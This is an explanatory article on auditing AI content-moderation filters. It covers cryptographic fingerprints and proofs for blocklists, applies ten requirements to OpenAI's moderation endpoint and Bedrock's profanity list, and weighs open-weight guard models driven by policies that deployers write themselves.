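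The list's published fingerprint is computed with a Merkle tree, and changing a single letter in one entry changes it. An auditor who has read the list can calculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one, and a deployer can see on which days the list changed.

The provider can also prove that one word is on the list without revealing the rest. It discloses the word, its random number and one hash for each level of the tree, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint from these. For a list of 1,000 words, this takes ten hashes. If AWS sent such a proof with every block, the bank could confirm that "bitch" was on the list in June.

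To find out whether the word was already on the list in May, the bank would need proof that it was absent. A simple way to provide this is to keep the list in alphabetical order and show that "bimbo" and "bollocks" were next to each other in May, which leaves no room for "bitch". This reveals two other entries, but cryptographers have designed more complicated proofs that avoid this leak.

A dishonest provider might give auditors one fingerprint and some customers another. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues propose putting every fingerprint in a log that the provider can add to but not rewrite. The provider would post the state of the log on a public noticeboard, or outside witnesses would confirm that the log agrees with earlier versions.

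### Approval, proof of absence and late notice

A fingerprint shows that a list has changed, but not whether the entries are any good. Scheffler and colleagues designed three further checks for this.

In the first, outside groups certify the list. *SoK* (2023), a survey of ways to moderate encrypted messages, explains that this uses threshold signatures, which are valid only if enough groups take part. The rule might require any three of five child safety organisations, for example, so one organisation acting alone, or under pressure from a government, couldn't add an image to the list. In a similar proposal by Thomas and colleagues, every entry carries the signatures of the organisations that supplied it, and the user's phone ignores a match to an entry with too few signatures.

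The second check proves that a particular lawful image isn't on the list. If people suspected that a company was searching for a famous protest photograph, the company could prove that it wasn't without revealing the list.

The third check ensures that users receive a delayed notice if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures. Without the notice, they might never find out that the company had seen the picture.

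Scheffler and colleagues describe their methods as practical and compatible with existing systems, but accept that technology can't fully resolve whether people should trust the list or the software that applies it. Few designers of such systems have gone this far. *SoK* found 82 designs in which users have to rely on something the service controls or promises, and only about half mentioned transparency.

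### How much of this works for words

The fingerprint itself works for any kind of list. A provider could easily publish one for its profanity list, and deployers would no longer have to infer a silent update from a sudden increase in blocks.

Proof of absence would also work well, perhaps better than it does for images. The political words on Copilot's list are short and easy to name, so GitHub could prove that "Israel" and "socialist" were no longer on it. The proof would have to cover the matching rules too, since substring matching can block words that aren't on the list. Thomas and colleagues suggest including the software in the fingerprint, which would also reveal changes to the rules.

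Hiding the entries is harder for a list of words than for a list of photos, because people can test every word in a dictionary but not every possible photo. Secret random numbers protect a published fingerprint, but a filter that runs on users' devices has to compare their words with some form of the list. CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer security response centre, describes a tool that tracks terms with Bloom filters instead of readable keyword lists. A Bloom filter is a long row of zeros and ones in which each listed word switches several positions to one. The software treats a word as listed if all of its positions are ones. Other words may have switched them on by chance, so the filter occasionally matches a word that was never on the list. Thomas and colleagues want to rule out such accidents. In their design, the phone needs the company's help with each lookup but doesn't reveal the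 word, so the company could limit how many words each person tests.

Certification would be the hardest part to transfer, because no established organisations decide what counts as profanity. Thomas and colleagues think only a few kinds of content, such as child abuse images and fraudulent websites, currently have the expert-checked lists their system needs. A panel for profanity could include linguists and groups representing people targeted by slurs, but the annotators in the IYKYK study barely agreed on which uses were reclaimed. If three of five groups signed an entry to approve it, the other two might still have good reasons for objecting.

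Late notice would help most where people never see a block, such as when a developer leaves a website out of training data. It would help less when a chatbot refuses a bank customer's question, because she already knows it was refused and needs to know why.

A classifier uses a trained model instead of a list. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on the risks of scanning people's devices, explains that whoever would otherwise supply the list of hashes trains the model. A provider can publish a fingerprint of the finished model, which would reveal every retraining. But while it could prove that a list doesn't contain "immigrant", it can't prove the equivalent for a model, because the model scores any sentence it receives.

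These designs mostly concern software on the user's own device, while AWS and Microsoft run the Bedrock and Azure filters on their own servers. AWS could publish a fingerprint of one list and use another. Attaching a proof to each block would make this risky, because a block without a valid proof must have been caused by something other than the published list. The proofs wouldn't expose a filter that secretly blocked less than it should.

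### Ten requirements, applied to two services

Auditors also need a standard to judge a filter by. Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for whatever researchers use in place of Perspective. Five are technical, and five are about how people run the replacement. The table applies the requirements to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Bedrock's profanity list, based on what the two companies publish about each.

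| Requirement | What it asks for | OpenAI moderation endpoint | Bedrock profanity list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed version that others can cite and use again | Partly: dated model name, but a warning of upgrades | No version named |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where that stops applying | Partly: short definitions of categories | No: only "conventional definitions" |
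| Context | Information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages | No separate place for it | No: matches words |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | Not documented | No: a word matches or it doesn't |
| Languages | Separate results for every supported language | Accuracy figures by category | Languages not stated |
| Independence | Open-source software, free of any one vendor and of the systems it evaluates | No | No |
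| Transparency | Model, training data and annotation rules open to outside audit | No | No |
| Legitimacy | Definitions written with affected communities, with disagreements recorded | No process described | No process described |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with findings and corrections published | Only OpenAI's own test results | No results published |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that one can't end the service by leaving | No: depends on OpenAI | No: depends on AWS |

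Hartmann and colleagues judge that OpenAI's endpoint fails the first two requirements because the model behind the name "latest" can change. But OpenAI also offers a dated name, so it seems fairer to say that the endpoint partly meets the first requirement. They warn, more convincingly, that a free service controlled by one company recreates the dependence that made Perspective's closure so disruptive.

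The profanity list meets none of the ten criteria, though some don't fit it well. Hartmann and colleagues had in mind tools that researchers use to measure toxicity, and a bank may not care whether its word list records disagreement among annotators. But the bank needs to know the list's version, which languages it covers and how AWS defines profanity. AWS could add all of this to its guide without revealing the words on the list.

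Some of the requirements are hard for anyone to meet because they call for personal information about speakers and annotators. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge the privacy risk and haven't estimated what a replacement would cost. They point to a precedent for shared control. In 2022, Meta handed Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

Open software doesn't automatically meet the requirements either. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it may score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that met both of the first two requirements.

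### Filters that follow the deployer's own policy

A deployer can avoid the secret list by running an open-weight guard model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. With some of these models, the deployer also writes the policy in ordinary language and sends it with each message.

A forum for dog breeders might write, "Block insults aimed at a person. Allow 'bitch' when it means a female dog." Google's ShieldGemma reads such a policy together with a message and a question about whether the message breaks it. The model gives a number to every word that could come next in its answer, and the software compares only "Yes" and "No". If *y* and *n* are the numbers for those two words, then:

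score = *e*^*y* / (*e*^*y* + *e*^*n*)

If "Yes" gets 1.2 and "No" gets 0.8, the score is 0.60, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the message. If the sentence about female dogs raises the number for "No" to 1.5, the score falls to 0.43 and the message passes. The breeders can make this change in a few minutes.

Guard models differ in how much of this control they give deployers. *Policy Over Purpose* found that only systems with a policy in their instructions could be steered. ShieldGemma's standard hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to protected groups, and a deployer can read and rewrite both parts. Hartmann and colleagues place Llama Guard in the same group, though Llama Guard 3 comes with a ready-made list of hazards. WildGuard's categories were set during training, so a deployer that disagrees with them would have to retrain the model or choose another.

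The deployer also keeps the copy it downloaded, so nobody can change the filter without its knowledge. It can test as many texts as its computers can handle, and customers' messages don't have to go to another company. If someone complains, the deployer can quote the rule it meant to apply, which would help a forum in the EU that has to give authors reasons for removing their posts.

### What the deployer takes on

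Checking every post with a large language model is often too slow and expensive for big platforms, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). If one computer takes a fifth of a second per message, it can check 432,000 messages a day, which is plenty for a breeders' forum. A platform with ten million messages a day would need 24 such computers.

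Large platforms usually save money by letting a small, fast classifier handle the clear cases and sending only the doubtful ones to the language model. If 5% of messages were doubtful, two computers would be enough. But the small classifier would decide the other 95% alone, so if it came from a provider, most decisions would still depend on rules the deployer didn't write.

Writing the policy also takes skill. *Policy Over Purpose* cites earlier studies in which a language model's results changed with capital letters, punctuation or the order of the examples in its instructions. A moderator who tidies up the policy's wording could therefore unintentionally change which posts the filter blocks. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track versions of these instructions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. To avoid making silent updates of its own, a forum that edits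 its policy should save the old version, record the date and run its control set again.

The model may not follow the policy closely. When researchers gave ShieldGemma an explanation of reclaimed slurs, it mostly became more lenient about slurs in general. Training also leaves models with biases of their own. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which some language models tended to miss abuse, while others, including GPT-3.5, tended to flag too much. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and sets of instructions. Two forums with identical policies could therefore get different results because they had downloaded different models, and the model makers' choices would still affect what people could write.

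A deployer that keeps one version also has to add new insults to the policy on its own, and a forum run by volunteers may not hear of one for months. A large provider sees messages from thousands of businesses and can notice new insults sooner. Deployers could share policies and updates, but somebody would have to maintain the shared version, and the smaller forums would probably adopt it without reading it closely.

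The deployer's own choices can be as hard to see as the provider's. A bank could write a policy that blocks complaints about its fees, and its customers would get the same polite refusal as the dog breeder. Even with an open-weight model, the bank wouldn't have to publish that policy. It also has an obvious reason to block criticism of itself, while AWS has little reason to care.

Outsiders would also find thousands of private policies harder to check than a few large filters. One audit of a provider's filter can help every business that uses it. If 1,000 deployers each wrote their own policy, auditors would need 1,000 tests. At 2,280 texts per dialect comparison, those tests would require 2.28 million texts, and few researchers would spend 38 hours preparing a test for a single forum.

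A deployer can make this easier by publishing its policy, the name of the model and its threshold. Anyone could then download the same model and reproduce the deployer's decisions on their own texts, which nobody outside AWS can do with the profanity list. The breeders' forum would lose little by publishing these details, since its members already know the terms they use for their dogs.
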